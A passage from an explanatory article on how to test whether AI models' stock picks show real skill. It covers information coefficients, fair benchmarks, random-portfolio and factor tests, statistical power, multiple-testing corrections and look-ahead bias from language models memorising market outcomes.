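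Qian and Hua tested this idea on 60 strategies for US stocks between 1987 and 2003. They removed the portfolios' exposure to the market, 13 other broad factors and 55 industries, which should have made the bets far more independent. One strategy favoured companies with high gross profits relative to their total value. With about 2,700 stocks, the simple law implies an annual information ratio of 1.26 for this strategy, but the actual ratio was 0.90, close to its ICIR of 0.91. For a strategy based on forecast earnings relative to price, the law implies 0.70, but the actual ratio was 0.38 and the ICIR 0.41.

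### A profitable top group with an IC near zero

The IC gives the middle and bottom of the list as much weight as the top, but many investors buy only from the top. Suppose a system's top tenth returns one percentage point a month more than the other stocks, and the system orders the remaining 90% at random. With a volatility of 8%, the IC is about 0.02. The conversion formula then gives the top tenth an excess return over the universe of about 0.3%, when the actual figure is 0.9%, because the formula spreads the skill evenly over the whole list. If the system also made mistakes lower down, such as strong sells that rose, the IC could fall to zero without changing the top group's return.

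A high IC can also come mostly from the bottom of the list. Lin and colleagues trained one of their models to maximise the IC directly, and it reached 0.115, nearly three times the 0.042 of the decision trees trained to predict returns. Yet its top tenth returned 1.01% a month, against 1.37% for the trees'. It was much better at finding losers, as its bottom tenth lost 1.20% a month while the trees' gained 0.12%. The IC and the portfolio returns favour different models partly because the IC counts all companies equally, whereas the portfolios held more of the larger ones. An investor who could sell short would have earned more with the high-IC model, but one who could only buy would have earned more with the trees, although with larger swings and about the same return per unit of risk.

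## What should the picks be compared with?

The right comparison for a portfolio of top-rated stocks depends on which other explanation for its returns the investor wants to rule out: a rising market, the weighting of the stocks, luck, or a lean toward a broad group of companies.

Even a simple count of correct buy calls should be compared with how often the stocks rose. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies. When all three models made a call on the same stock in a calm market, all three calls were buys 97% of the time. Stocks rise more often than they fall in most periods, so many of these calls would have been right even if the models had no skill. The unanimous buys were right 8.6 percentage points more often than the stocks rose in general, and 7.0 points more often when the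 market had recently fallen.

### Index funds and equal weights

Most people would first compare the picks with an index fund. The S&P 500 and most other large indices are capitalisation-weighted, so each company's weight is proportional to its total market value. Researchers usually put the same amount of money into each pick. The picks' return can therefore differ from the index's even if the system has no skill.

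In a hypothetical universe of three companies, A makes up 70% of the total market value and returns 1%, while B and C make up 15% each and return 4% and 7%. An index weighted by market value returns 0.70 × 1% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.15 × 7% = 2.35%. A system that picks A and C in equal amounts earns 4% and appears to beat the index by 1.65 percentage points. But equal amounts of all three companies would also have earned 4%, so the whole difference came from the weighting.

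The effect can be large. *Benchmarking UK Mutual Fund Performance*, by Clare, O'Sullivan and Sherman, cites a simulation with the 1,000 largest US companies in which 99 of 100 random baskets of 30 equally weighted stocks beat the capitalisation-weighted portfolio. Equal weighting puts more money into smaller and cheaper companies, which had done well. The same baskets would tend to trail the capitalisation-weighted portfolio in a year when a few very large companies lead the market. Burns Statistics' *Random Portfolios* (2009) notes more generally that a benchmark is easier to beat in some years than in others.

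An equal-weighted version of the universe is therefore the fairer passive benchmark for equal-weighted picks, and Fatouros and Metaxas use one for MarketSenseAI. The ordinary index still matters to an investor who would otherwise buy a cheap index fund, but beating it is weak evidence of skill in picking stocks.

The benchmark also has to contain the same stocks that the model can choose from. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested agents on 56 large US companies. An equal-weighted portfolio of these stocks returned 40.1% in 2020, while an S&P 500 fund returned 17.2%. The portfolio did better because the list consists of companies that are large today. An agent choosing at random from that list would probably have beaten the fund. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2008) ran ten random strategies on a stock list with the same defect. From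 2001 to 2006, the strategies gained 9.1% a year on average and strongly outperformed the S&P 500.

### The random-portfolio test

A passive benchmark gives a single number, so it doesn't show how easily luck could have beaten it. A random-portfolio test estimates this by building many portfolios without skill. The idea goes back at least to 1965, according to Burns Statistics, and Burns (2004), in *Performance Measurement via Random Portfolios*, argues that it measures skill better than the usual comparison with a benchmark. For monthly picks, the procedure is:

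1. On each date, count the system's picks, n.
2. Draw n stocks at random, without repeats, from the same date's universe, and average their forward returns.
3. Average the results over all dates to get one random track record.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, often 10,000.
5. Find the share of random records below the real one, which is its percentile. The share that did at least as well is the p-value.

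The average random basket earns the return of the equal-weighted universe. If the universe has N stocks with returns r₁ to r_N, each stock has a chance n/N of entering the basket, where its weight is 1/n:

expected return = Σ (n/N) × (1/n) × rᵢ = (1/N) × Σ rᵢ

So the draws only add an estimate of the spread around the existing benchmark, the universe's return. With 35 picks from 467 stocks and a volatility of 8%, a random basket's monthly return has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points around that benchmark. Over 24 months, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.27 points, so a system whose picks beat the universe by 0.6 points a month would have a p-value of about 0.01. Drawing 100,000 baskets instead of 10,000 would make the p-value more precise but would not add to the 24 months of evidence.

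### Why the p-value can be too small

The test holds the dates, universe, number of stocks and weighting fixed. Its main flaw is that it does not control for the type of stock.

Suppose that banks make up 15% of the universe but 40% of the picks, because the system predicts that interest rates will help them. In a month when banks beat other stocks by 6 points, this tilt alone adds 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 points to the picks' return over the universe, and it subtracts 1.5 points when banks trail by 6. Random baskets of 35 stocks almost never contain 40% banks, so bank performance rarely affects their returns this much. The MarketSenseAI data had a milder tilt, with financial companies making up about 25% of the strong buys in the first six months, against 15% of the universe.

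A small correlation among the picks is enough to distort the test. If the returns of n picks relative to the universe have an average correlation of ρ, the basket's true standard deviation is √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times what it would be if the picks were independent draws. With 35 picks and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.64. That raises the monthly standard deviation from 1.3 points to 2.1, and the p-value in the example above from about 0.01 to about 0.09.

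A small p-value shows only that the system did not pick at random. A system that always buys banks will also land near the top of the random distribution whenever banks do well.

Financial economists ran into this problem long before language models. Mitchell and Stafford (2000), in *Managerial Decisions and Long-Term Stock Price Performance*, found that test statistics in studies of returns in the years after events such as mergers were up to four times too large, because the studies' resampling methods treated each company's abnormal return as independent. Lyon, Barber and Tsai (1999), in *Improved Methods for Tests of Long-Run Abnormal Stock Returns*, found that two standard approaches worked well for random samples of companies but were often unreliable for nonrandom samples. A list of AI picks is a nonrandom sample by design. The error from assuming independence is probably smaller over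 one month than over several years, because correlations between abnormal returns tend to grow with the length of the period.

One remedy is to draw each random stock from the same group as the pick it replaces. Wang swapped every holding for a random stock from the same sector, keeping the day and the weight, and repeated this 200 times for each run. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) replaces each start-up investment with a random one from the same year, industry cluster and region. *Randomized Control in Performance Analysis and Empirical Asset Pricing* (2024) uses a more flexible version, in which the random portfolios must stay within set limits on risk and factor exposure.

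Drawing comparison stocks from the same sector gives the system no credit for any skill at choosing sectors, so it makes sense to report results with and without this restriction. The groups also shrink quickly as criteria are added. Splitting 467 stocks by 11 sectors, three sizes and three levels of past return leaves fewer than five stocks per group on average.

Another remedy is to make the random portfolios hold their stocks for as long as the real one does. If technology stocks lead for half a year and the system holds the same ones throughout, it benefits from the same luck in all six months. Random portfolios that are redrawn every month spread that luck across many stocks. *Not fooled by randomness* describes a method that instead starts from the actual holdings and makes random trades over the evaluation period, matching the real portfolio's turnover.

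The simplest remedy is to drop the random baskets, subtract the universe's return from the picks' return in each month, and compute the t-statistic of the mean difference. The measured variation then includes the swings caused by a bank tilt. In the example, t = 0.6 / 2.1 × √24 = 1.4, which is unconvincing. This should be the main test for a monthly system, with the random-portfolio result as a supplement. The choice of test can matter a great deal. MarketSenseAI's strong buys had a random-portfolio p-value of 0.003, but a regression of the same 19 monthly returns on the universe's return gave 0.17, or about 0.08 one-sided.

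### Factor regressions

The monthly differences can still be positive and steady because of factor exposure, for example if past winners do well throughout the test and the picks lean toward them. A factor regression estimates how much of the return came from such leanings. The usual six-factor version is:

R − cash = α + b₁ Market + b₂ Size + b₃ Value + b₄ Profitability + b₅ Investment + b₆ Momentum + error

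R is the portfolio's return in a given month. Market is the market's return above cash. Each of the other factors is the return of one group of stocks minus that of another:

- Size: small companies minus large ones.
- Value: companies with a high book value relative to their share price minus those with a low one.
- Profitability: highly profitable companies minus less profitable ones.
- Investment: companies that expand their assets slowly minus those that expand quickly.
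- Momentum: the past year's winners minus its losers.

The coefficients b₁ to b₆, called loadings, measure how strongly the portfolio moved with each factor. The intercept α is how much more the portfolio earned, on average, than a mix of the factors with the same loadings would have earned.

Suppose the picks earned 1.6% a month above cash, with loadings of 1.1 on the market, −0.4 on value, 0.3 on momentum and zero on the other factors. Over the same months, the market averaged 0.9% a month above cash, while the value factor returned an average of −0.5% and the momentum factor 0.5%. The factors account for 1.1 × 0.9 + (−0.4) × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.34% a month, which leaves an alpha of 0.26% a month.

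The loadings also show what kinds of stocks a model picks. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports them for portfolios of the stocks that an AI agent ranked highest and lowest. The top portfolios had value loadings between −0.33 and −0.64, so they behaved like expensive growth stocks. The top 20 had almost no momentum loading, but the bottom 20 had a strongly negative one, which suggests that the agent gave low ranks to stocks that had recently fallen. Shorting the bottom 20 would therefore partly have been a standard momentum bet. The top 20 still had a positive alpha after controlling for all six factors.

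Alpha depends heavily on which factors the researcher includes. In *Overshooting the Coordinate* (2026), a ranking of stocks only by past return had an alpha of 92.6 basis points under a model with market, size and value factors. Adding a momentum factor changed the alpha to −7.1 basis points. A thesis-writing system that only picked past winners would look just as skilled if momentum were left out.

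Clare and colleagues combined the regression with random portfolios. They compared the alpha of each of 652 British funds with the alphas of 1,000 random baskets over the same months. With only the market factor in the regression, 89 funds beat the random baskets at the 5% level. Adding size and value raised the number to 124, because the random baskets leaned toward small companies and the added factors accounted for part of their alpha. Adding momentum cut the number to 34.

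The regression needs a lot of data. With 24 monthly returns and seven coefficients to estimate, alpha is very imprecise. Even with about a year of daily returns, alpha in Wang's runs had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year, so it would have had to be at least roughly 14% to count as significant. The regression also assumes constant loadings, but MarketSenseAI's largest sector shifted from financials to technology during the test. The method can also produce false positives. *Evaluating Mutual Fund Performance* simulated funds with ordinary performance and found that standard measures often indicated abnormal performance.

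The return series has to come from a portfolio that someone could hold. Zhang also tested a trading rule that bought on a combined signal from the three models and sold on a sell signal from DeepSeek. The money invested under this rule had a market loading of 1.63. Averaging over individual calls made the rule look cautious, with a loading of 0.69, because that method treats each "sell" as a bet against the stock, while in the portfolio a sale only closed an existing position.

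### Matching each stock with similar ones

A researcher who knows a portfolio's holdings can measure its leanings directly instead of inferring them from its returns. *Measuring Mutual Fund Performance with Characteristic-Based Benchmarks* (Daniel, Grinblatt and colleagues, 1997) sorts stocks into five groups by size, five by book value relative to market value and five by the previous year's return. The combinations form 125 passive portfolios, and each stock's benchmark is the portfolio with the same characteristics.

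If a pick returns 6%, its matched portfolio returns 5% and the universe returns 2%, the pick beats the universe by four percentage points but similar stocks by only one. Daniel and colleagues call the average difference between picks and their matched portfolios characteristic selectivity. They studied more than 2,500 US equity funds from 1975 to 1994 and found some selectivity, particularly among aggressive-growth funds, but no skill at timing shifts between characteristics.

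Matching adjusts as soon as the holdings change, and it doesn't require estimating factor loadings. *On Mutual Fund Investment Styles* also cites some evidence in its favor, a finding that stocks' characteristics explain differences in average returns better than their factor loadings do. But matching is coarse. A universe of 467 large companies has fewer than four per group on average, and the three characteristics don't include sector, so a rally in bank shares can still be mistaken for skill.

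Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (*From Knowing to Doing*, 2026) avoid small groups by running a daily regression across stocks, which splits an agent's return into market, style and stock-selection parts. Market and style exposure explained most of the returns of the ten language-model agents they tested on large Chinese companies.

### Does the score add anything to known signals?

The IC has the same problem, because a positive IC may only mean that the scores restate something investors can look up for free, such as a company's sector, size or past performance. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) gives a reason to expect this, since it found that language models have built-in preferences on all three, which differ from model to model.

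The incremental IC measures how well the scores predict returns after known signals are removed from them. On each date, the researcher regresses the scores on characteristics such as past return, size, sector and recent changes in analysts' earnings forecasts. The residual is the part of each score that these characteristics do not explain. The incremental IC is the correlation between the residuals and forward returns, averaged over dates and tested like an ordinary IC.

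Here is an invented date with five stocks and one characteristic, the past year's return:

| Stock | Past return | Score | Predicted score | Residual | Forward return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +30% | 76 | 70 | +6 | +3% |
| B | +20% | 54 | 60 | −6 | +1% |
| C | +10% | 47 | 50 | −3 | +4% |
| D | 0% | 40 | 40 | 0 | +2% |
| E | −10% | 33 | 30 | +3 | −2% |

The scores have an IC of 0.5, but they rank the stocks in the same order as past returns do, so an investor could have got the same IC from past returns alone. The regression line is 40 plus the past return in percent, and subtracting it from the scores leaves the residuals in the table. From highest to lowest, the residuals are A, E, D, C, B. The squared differences between their ranks and those of the forward returns add up to 20, so the incremental IC is 1 − (6 × 20) / (5 × 24) = 0.

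The result depends on which characteristics are included. *Supply Chain Propagation of Textual Signals* (2026) tests a text-based signal alongside four characteristics taken from price and return data, and the signal's t-statistic is still −2.64. The controls leave out value, profitability and investment, and adding them could shrink the effect further. The paper is therefore too generous in calling its result a conservative lower bound on the signal's predictive power.

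Coarse labels also cause a problem, because the residuals of stocks labelled "hold" differ only when the stocks' characteristics differ. If the system tends to favour past winners, the holds with the highest past returns get the lowest residuals. Ranking by residual is then largely ranking by past return in reverse, so the incremental IC can turn negative in a month when past winners outperform, even if the labels contain useful information. A better test for such a system is to run one Fama-MacBeth regression of forward returns on the label and the characteristics, and test the average coefficient on the label.

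## How much of a result can be luck?

A useless system can have a positive IC or beat a fair benchmark by chance. How likely this is depends mostly on how many dates the test covers and how many versions of the system the researchers tried.

### How long a test has to run

A test's power is its chance of detecting skill that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. At the two-sided 5% level, the t-statistic has to exceed 1.96. If its expected value were exactly 1.96, bad luck would push it below the threshold half the time. To exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the expected value has to be 0.84 higher, or 2.8. Since the t-statistic of a mean IC is ICIR × √T, the number of dates needed is:

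T ≈ (2.8 / ICIR)²

If the mean monthly IC is 0.05 and its standard deviation is 0.10, the ICIR is 0.5 and the test needs about 32 months. If the mean is 0.02 with the same standard deviation, the test needs about 196 months, or more than 16 years. A forward test that began when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have about 48 months of results by now, enough to detect a mean IC of about 0.04 or higher.

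A short test also exaggerates the skill it finds. Suppose the true mean IC is 0.02 and the test runs for 24 months. The test has only about a 16% chance of a significant positive result, so a failure is weak evidence against skill. The measured mean IC has to reach 0.04 to be significant over that period, so any significant positive estimate is at least twice the true value.

### More stocks or more dates?

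On a single date, the IC of scores with no predictive power varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(N − 1), where N is the number of stocks. The standard deviation is 0.24 for 19 stocks, 0.12 for 74 (the average number of buys and strong buys in the MarketSenseAI data) and 0.05 for the full 467.

More stocks lower the noise floor, but they don't remove the variation that comes from shared movements, such as a rally in bank shares. Call the standard deviation of this shared part s. The variance of the IC is then roughly 1/(N − 1) + s². With an s of 0.09 and a mean IC of 0.05, the power formula gives:

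| Stocks | Noise floor | Standard deviation of the IC | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 200 |
| 74 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 68 |
| 467 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 32 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 26 |

Increasing the number of stocks from 19 to 467 shortens the test by 14 years, but a further increase to 5,000 shortens it by only six months. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026), a paper on the theory of quantitative investing, makes the same point using an effective number of stocks, which is far below the actual number when a few common factors drive the returns.

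When a study covers few stocks, their number can still be the main limit on what it can detect. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) examines whether an investor could notice within 30 trading days that a stock-ranking model had stopped working. With 86 stocks, the investor could have noticed in time only if the model's skill had almost entirely disappeared or reversed.

Rerunning the model on the same dates is also no substitute for testing it on new ones. *EvolveTrade* (2026) reports three runs of a simple trading agent in each of three test months. The agent's Sharpe ratio, averaged over each month's runs, ranged from −1.66 to 5.88 across months, while the standard deviation between runs within a month was at most 0.63. The reruns measured the model's randomness quite well, but the test still covered only three months of market history.

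### Variation from the model itself

In other systems, reruns differ much more. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that the same language model, trading directly on identical market data, can have a Sharpe ratio from −1 to +2. The model's actions varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make it always choose the most likely next word. Small differences can grow because each purchase changes the cash and holdings available for the next decision.

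Wang found that two runs of the same model over the same period, with different random seeds, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The seed in this benchmark only determines which aliases replace the companies' names, so it doesn't control the model's randomness. Pairs of runs with the same seed differed by about as much (5.4 points), although small changes to the code may have contributed to that difference.

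This makes it hard to rank the models. In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst of the six models were 8.7 points apart. If individual runs follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Six equally good models that each ran once would then have a gap of about 12 points between the best and the worst by luck alone. Three of the six models had only one run with hidden names in 2026, while the others had three to six, which makes their averages steadier.

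Averaging over many runs would reduce this variation, but not the uncertainty from testing on a single year of market history. That uncertainty is the main reason for the 7.2-point standard error of alpha in Wang's runs. The typical 95% interval for a Sharpe ratio was 3.9 wide, so an agent with a measured ratio of 1 could have a true ratio anywhere from about −1 to 3. This is close to the width expected in theory, because the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years tested. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 would take about 15 years of returns.

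### A repeatable score need not predict anything

Scores from a single date also vary, even though there are no earlier trades to compound the differences. For *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu asked an AI model to rate 30 stocks about 350 times each, spread over several dates. They randomly split the repeated scores for each stock and date into two halves and averaged each half. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.942, which they take as evidence that the randomness is negligible.

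That is true of the averages, but the portfolios in the main analysis used one query per stock per day. The correlation between those single scores and the averages of many was only 0.629. If single scores differ from the averages only because of random variation between answers, about 40% of the variance in a single score (0.629²) reflects the model's average score for the stock, and the rest is noise.

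Random noise in the scores weakens any real signal. If the stable opinions had an IC of 0.05, single queries would have an IC of about 0.03, and the 32-month test would have to run for about 79 months. Averaging ten queries would recover most of the loss, because their average would correlate at about 0.93 with the stable opinion. This is a good reason to run a system several times and take the mean or median, as Miyazaki and colleagues did.

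However, a stable opinion can still be wrong. A program that scored companies by the first letter of their names would give the same scores every time, but those scores wouldn't predict returns. In Chen and Pu's data, the correlation between the scores and the next day's returns across all stocks and dates was 0.00, although they found that the few highest-ranked stocks did well.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports a similar result from trading agents in live use. Its researchers replayed 416 recorded trading situations with three leading models. Some models repeated their choices more consistently than others, but where the choices varied, their average rank among the available options was between 0.486 and 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

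Adding agents doesn't help much if they all make the same mistakes. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) cites a finding that ten agents built on the same language model together forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters. That corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.7 between their errors.

### Trying many versions

A useless prompt tested at the 5% level has a 5% chance of looking significant. If a researcher tests 20 useless prompts whose results are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the researcher then publishes only one significant prompt, with a p-value of, say, 0.03, readers can't tell that 19 others were tested.

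When researchers report all their tests, readers can estimate how many strong results luck would produce. Wang checked 11 types of news, each in a good and a bad version, for price drift over the following five days. Two of the 22 combinations had a t-statistic of at least 2. Luck alone would produce about one such result on average, and two or more about 30% of the time, so Wang treats the two results as roughly what chance would give.

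The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 prompts and an overall level of 5%, each prompt's result has to be significant at the 0.25% level, which requires a t-statistic of about 3.0.

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, reached the same number by a different method. They argued that, because researchers had already proposed hundreds of factors to explain stock returns, a new one should need a t-statistic above 3.0, and most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. Later researchers disagree about how bad the problem is. Dehkordi and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which many published predictors failed to replicate, and a 2023 study in which most factors replicated once the researchers combined the evidence properly.

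With the higher hurdle, the expected t-statistic has to be about 3.84 instead of 2.8 for a test to have 80% power, so a system with an ICIR of 0.5 needs 59 months of data instead of 32. A system with an ICIR of 0.2 needs almost 31 years.

A result with a t-statistic above 3 can still shrink on new data. Dehkordi and colleagues trained a model to predict how company news would move large US stocks. They chose it as their main model because it had the highest IC among the eligible candidates in the last quarter of 2025 (0.065, t = 3.6). Its IC in the previous quarter was 0.055. In a test on January to July 2026, with the outcomes sealed until they had fixed their analysis, its IC was 0.020 (t = 1.7).

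Choosing the best candidate probably explains part of this decline, but not all of it. The researchers had picked their three commercial models using data from the earlier quarter, so the last quarter of 2025 was a fresh test of those models. The models' ICs still fell by roughly half from that quarter to 2026. The market may have been harder to predict in 2026, which is another reason to test over more dates.

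### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Harvey and colleagues' hurdle is the same for everyone. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction that depends on how much searching the researcher did. It first estimates how high a Sharpe ratio the best of N useless strategies would have. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), an online tutorial, gives this threshold as:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

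N is the number of independent trials, V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across them, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability, on a bell curve, that corresponds to:

(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²)

SR is the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, not annualised, and T is the number of returns. Skewness measures whether the returns are skewed toward large losses or large gains, and kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are. Skewness and kurtosis matter because a strategy with many small gains and a rare large loss can have a high Sharpe ratio until the loss happens. Researchers usually want a deflated Sharpe ratio above 0.95.

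Suppose a developer backtests 20 unrelated prompts over 24 months and the best one has an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.5. If the returns follow a bell curve and the developer had tried only that prompt, the formula would give 0.98, a convincing result. But the best of 20 useless prompts would be expected to reach about 1.34 over two years. The formula gives 0.58 against that threshold, hardly better than a coin toss.

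*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested 901 versions of a strategy that trades PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.423, so the result was not distinguishable from luck.

N, the number of independent trials, is the hardest input to get right. Twenty rewordings of one prompt will mostly pick the same stocks, so counting them as 20 trials overstates N. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore estimates the effective number. The more common error is to understate N by leaving out trials that the researcher abandoned early or forgot. Dehkordi and colleagues avoided this by logging all 545 variants they evaluated. None of their planned trading strategies passed after costs.

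### The choices that go uncounted

A study of AI-written theses involves many choices that researchers may not think of as separate tests:

- **Prompt:** the wording, the assigned role and the documents included.
- **Model:** which one, which version and how many queries per stock.
- **Horizon:** Chen and Pu collected scores for six horizons and reported portfolios for four of them, in sizes from 10 to 100 stocks.
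- **Label subset:** all labels, or only the buys and strong buys that Fatouros and Metaxas used for their IC.
- **Universe:** an index, a sector or a list of well-known companies.
- **Weighting:** equal amounts or amounts in proportion to company size.
- **Start date:** Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy, for example, did far better in late 2021 than in early 2024.
- **One-sided tests:** these halve the p-value when the result has the hoped-for sign.

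Two options for each of these eight choices would give 2⁸ = 256 versions of the study. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about AI experiments in general, noting that many of the choices are easy to change and have no obvious default. Because the versions overlap heavily, trying all 256 is less likely to produce a lucky result than running 256 independent tests, but still much more likely than running one.

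Researchers can make this mistake without running all the versions. Someone who sees a weak result for the whole universe might decide that small companies have too little news coverage, drop them and get a significant result. With different data, the same person might have dropped banks. Each decision is sensible, but the p-value is valid only if the researcher would have made the same decision whatever the data looked like.

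The wording of a prompt can also bias the analysis when AI agents do the research. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave three commercial agents identical sets of simulated data and asked whether returns were predictable. In some cases, the prompt included one extra sentence about earlier research. Opus concluded that returns were predictable in 32% of cases when the sentence was sceptical, 46% without it, and 61% when it was optimistic. The corresponding figures for Terra were 34%, 68% and 87%. The optimistic sentence also led to more conclusions that returns were predictable when the data contained no signal.

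### Selection by journals and vendors

Even if every researcher ran only one test, readers would see a biased sample of the results. Bailey and López de Prado note that researchers and investment managers tend to report only positive outcomes. Suppose 50 companies each build a useless stock-picking system and test it honestly for two years. On average, one or two will beat their benchmark with a t-statistic above 1.96, and there is a 72% chance that at least one will. The successful companies advertise their record, while most of the others change their product or say nothing.

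A single vendor can also produce this effect by running several versions of a system and selling the one with the best record. A forward test doesn't prevent this, because the vendor can record every version's predictions in advance and still choose among the versions after seeing the results. The deflated Sharpe ratio could correct for the choice, but only if the vendor discloses how many versions it ran and how much their results varied.

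## Does the model remember what happened next?

Even if a backtest gives the model only documents from September 2023, its predictions can still draw on what share prices did in October, because the model's training text may run to 2025 and include news reports, annual reviews and forum posts about that month. This is a form of look-ahead bias, in which a prediction uses information from after its supposed date.

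If many articles describe an event together with its aftermath, a model trained on them can link the two without storing a table of prices. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives an extreme example. On 28 July 2020, Eastman Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open Meta model with a training cutoff of December 2023, whether Kodak's closing price went up or down on 29 July 2020, giving it only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a backtest gave this model the loan headline and the model classified it as good news, the backtest would count that as a successful forecast, even if the model was relying on its memory of the price rise.

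### Look-ahead and distraction

In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) pointed out that a model's knowledge of a company can distort its answers in two ways. The headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neither good nor bad news. A model that has learned that the earnings were poor may call it bad, which is look-ahead bias. If the model has only learned that Google generally did well, it may call the headline good, which Glasserman and Lin call the distraction effect. This effect can also occur after the training cutoff, because a company's old reputation can affect how the model interprets new text.

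Glasserman and Lin had GPT-3.5 rate headlines with and without company names, replacing the names and well-known products with "Blahblahblah", and simulated trading on both sets of ratings. From January 2015 to September 2021, which the training data covered, the ratings without names earned more, especially for large companies. Since recalling the outcome can only raise returns, they concluded that the names must have distracted the model from the content of the headlines, and that this lowered returns by more than look-ahead bias raised them. After the training cutoff, the difference was no longer statistically significant, although it was borderline for larger companies. The comparison measures only the net effect of distraction and look-ahead bias, so the bias could still have been large.

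*Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) isolated look-ahead bias by asking a model for things that nobody could have predicted. Sarkar and Vafa gave the model transcripts of companies' earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for the risks each company would face in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. They also tested the model with short biographies of candidates for the US House of Representatives, and it picked the winner 70–80% of the time in races decided by margins of 0.5% to 2%.

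Leaked knowledge of later events can be harder to spot than an anachronistic word. In one answer about the video-call company Zoom, the model also predicted competition as more companies moved to remote work. An analyst could have written that in 2019, but the model probably gave it more weight because of what happened in 2020. An investment thesis could contain many such judgments without mentioning any later event.

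*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) directly tested language models' recall of market data. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these tests GPT-4o gave closing values of the S&P 500 with an error below 1% for dates in its training period, and was much less accurate for later dates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that if a model may have memorised an outcome, a correct forecast of it cannot show whether the model can forecast.

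### Does recall affect the forecasts?

A model may have memorised an outcome without using it, so Gao and colleagues test for both. They ask the Kodak question for every company and date in their sample, and allow the answers "up", "down" and "unknown". Before a language model outputs a word, it assigns a probability to each possible word, and the researchers read off the probabilities of these three. They define lookahead propensity (LAP) as:

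LAP = P(up) + P(down)

LAP is near 1 when the model commits to a direction, right or wrong, and near 0 when it answers "unknown". For news about US companies from 2012 to 2023, LAP was essentially 0 in about 42% of cases and at least 0.95 in about 23%. In 2024, after the cutoff, it stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries. The recalled directions contained real information, because P(up) − P(down) predicted the next day's return with a t-statistic of 3.53 even when the model was given no headline.

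The researchers then had the same model rate each headline on Lopez-Lira and Tang's scale (1, 0 or −1) and estimated this regression:

next-day return = a × rating + b × LAP + c × (rating × LAP) + company and date effects

If the model only interprets the headline, its rating should predict returns equally well at every level of LAP, and c should be zero. A positive c means the ratings predict returns better where recall is stronger. The estimates were 0.141 for a and 0.162 for c (t = 3.64). Moving from a neutral to a good rating added 0.14 percentage points to the next day's return where the model recalled nothing, and 0.30 points where LAP was 1. The average effect, from a regression without LAP, was 0.21 points. If memory explains the whole difference between 0.14 and 0.21, it raised the average effect by about half.

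LAP was highest in 2020, a year of large price swings, so some of the difference may reflect larger price moves after high-LAP headlines rather than memory. The interaction was no longer significant in the 2024 data, but this does not settle the question, because LAP varied too little after the cutoff to estimate the interaction well. The model's ratings still predicted returns in 2024 (t = 6.47), which shows that it could do more than remember.

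The evidence of memory was weaker (t = 2.01) when the model forecast companies' capital spending from earnings calls. A one-standard-deviation rise in LAP strengthened the forecasts' effect by about 12%, compared with 32% for the headline ratings. The model also showed much less recall, with LAP below 0.2 in 96.3% of cases.

Wang found that some models had strong recall of past stock moves, but that this recall did not improve their forecasts. The models were asked, without being given any data, how named stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. The guesses of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25 (−0.05 to 0.55). The 2022 correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model.

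A correlation of 0.69 is much larger than the IC of 0.05 that many portfolio managers regard as good. If a system's scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with moves recalled this accurately, and contained no other information about returns, they would still correlate at about 0.07 with returns. However, some of the 0.69 may reflect memory of when the whole market fell, which would not help rank stocks on a single date.

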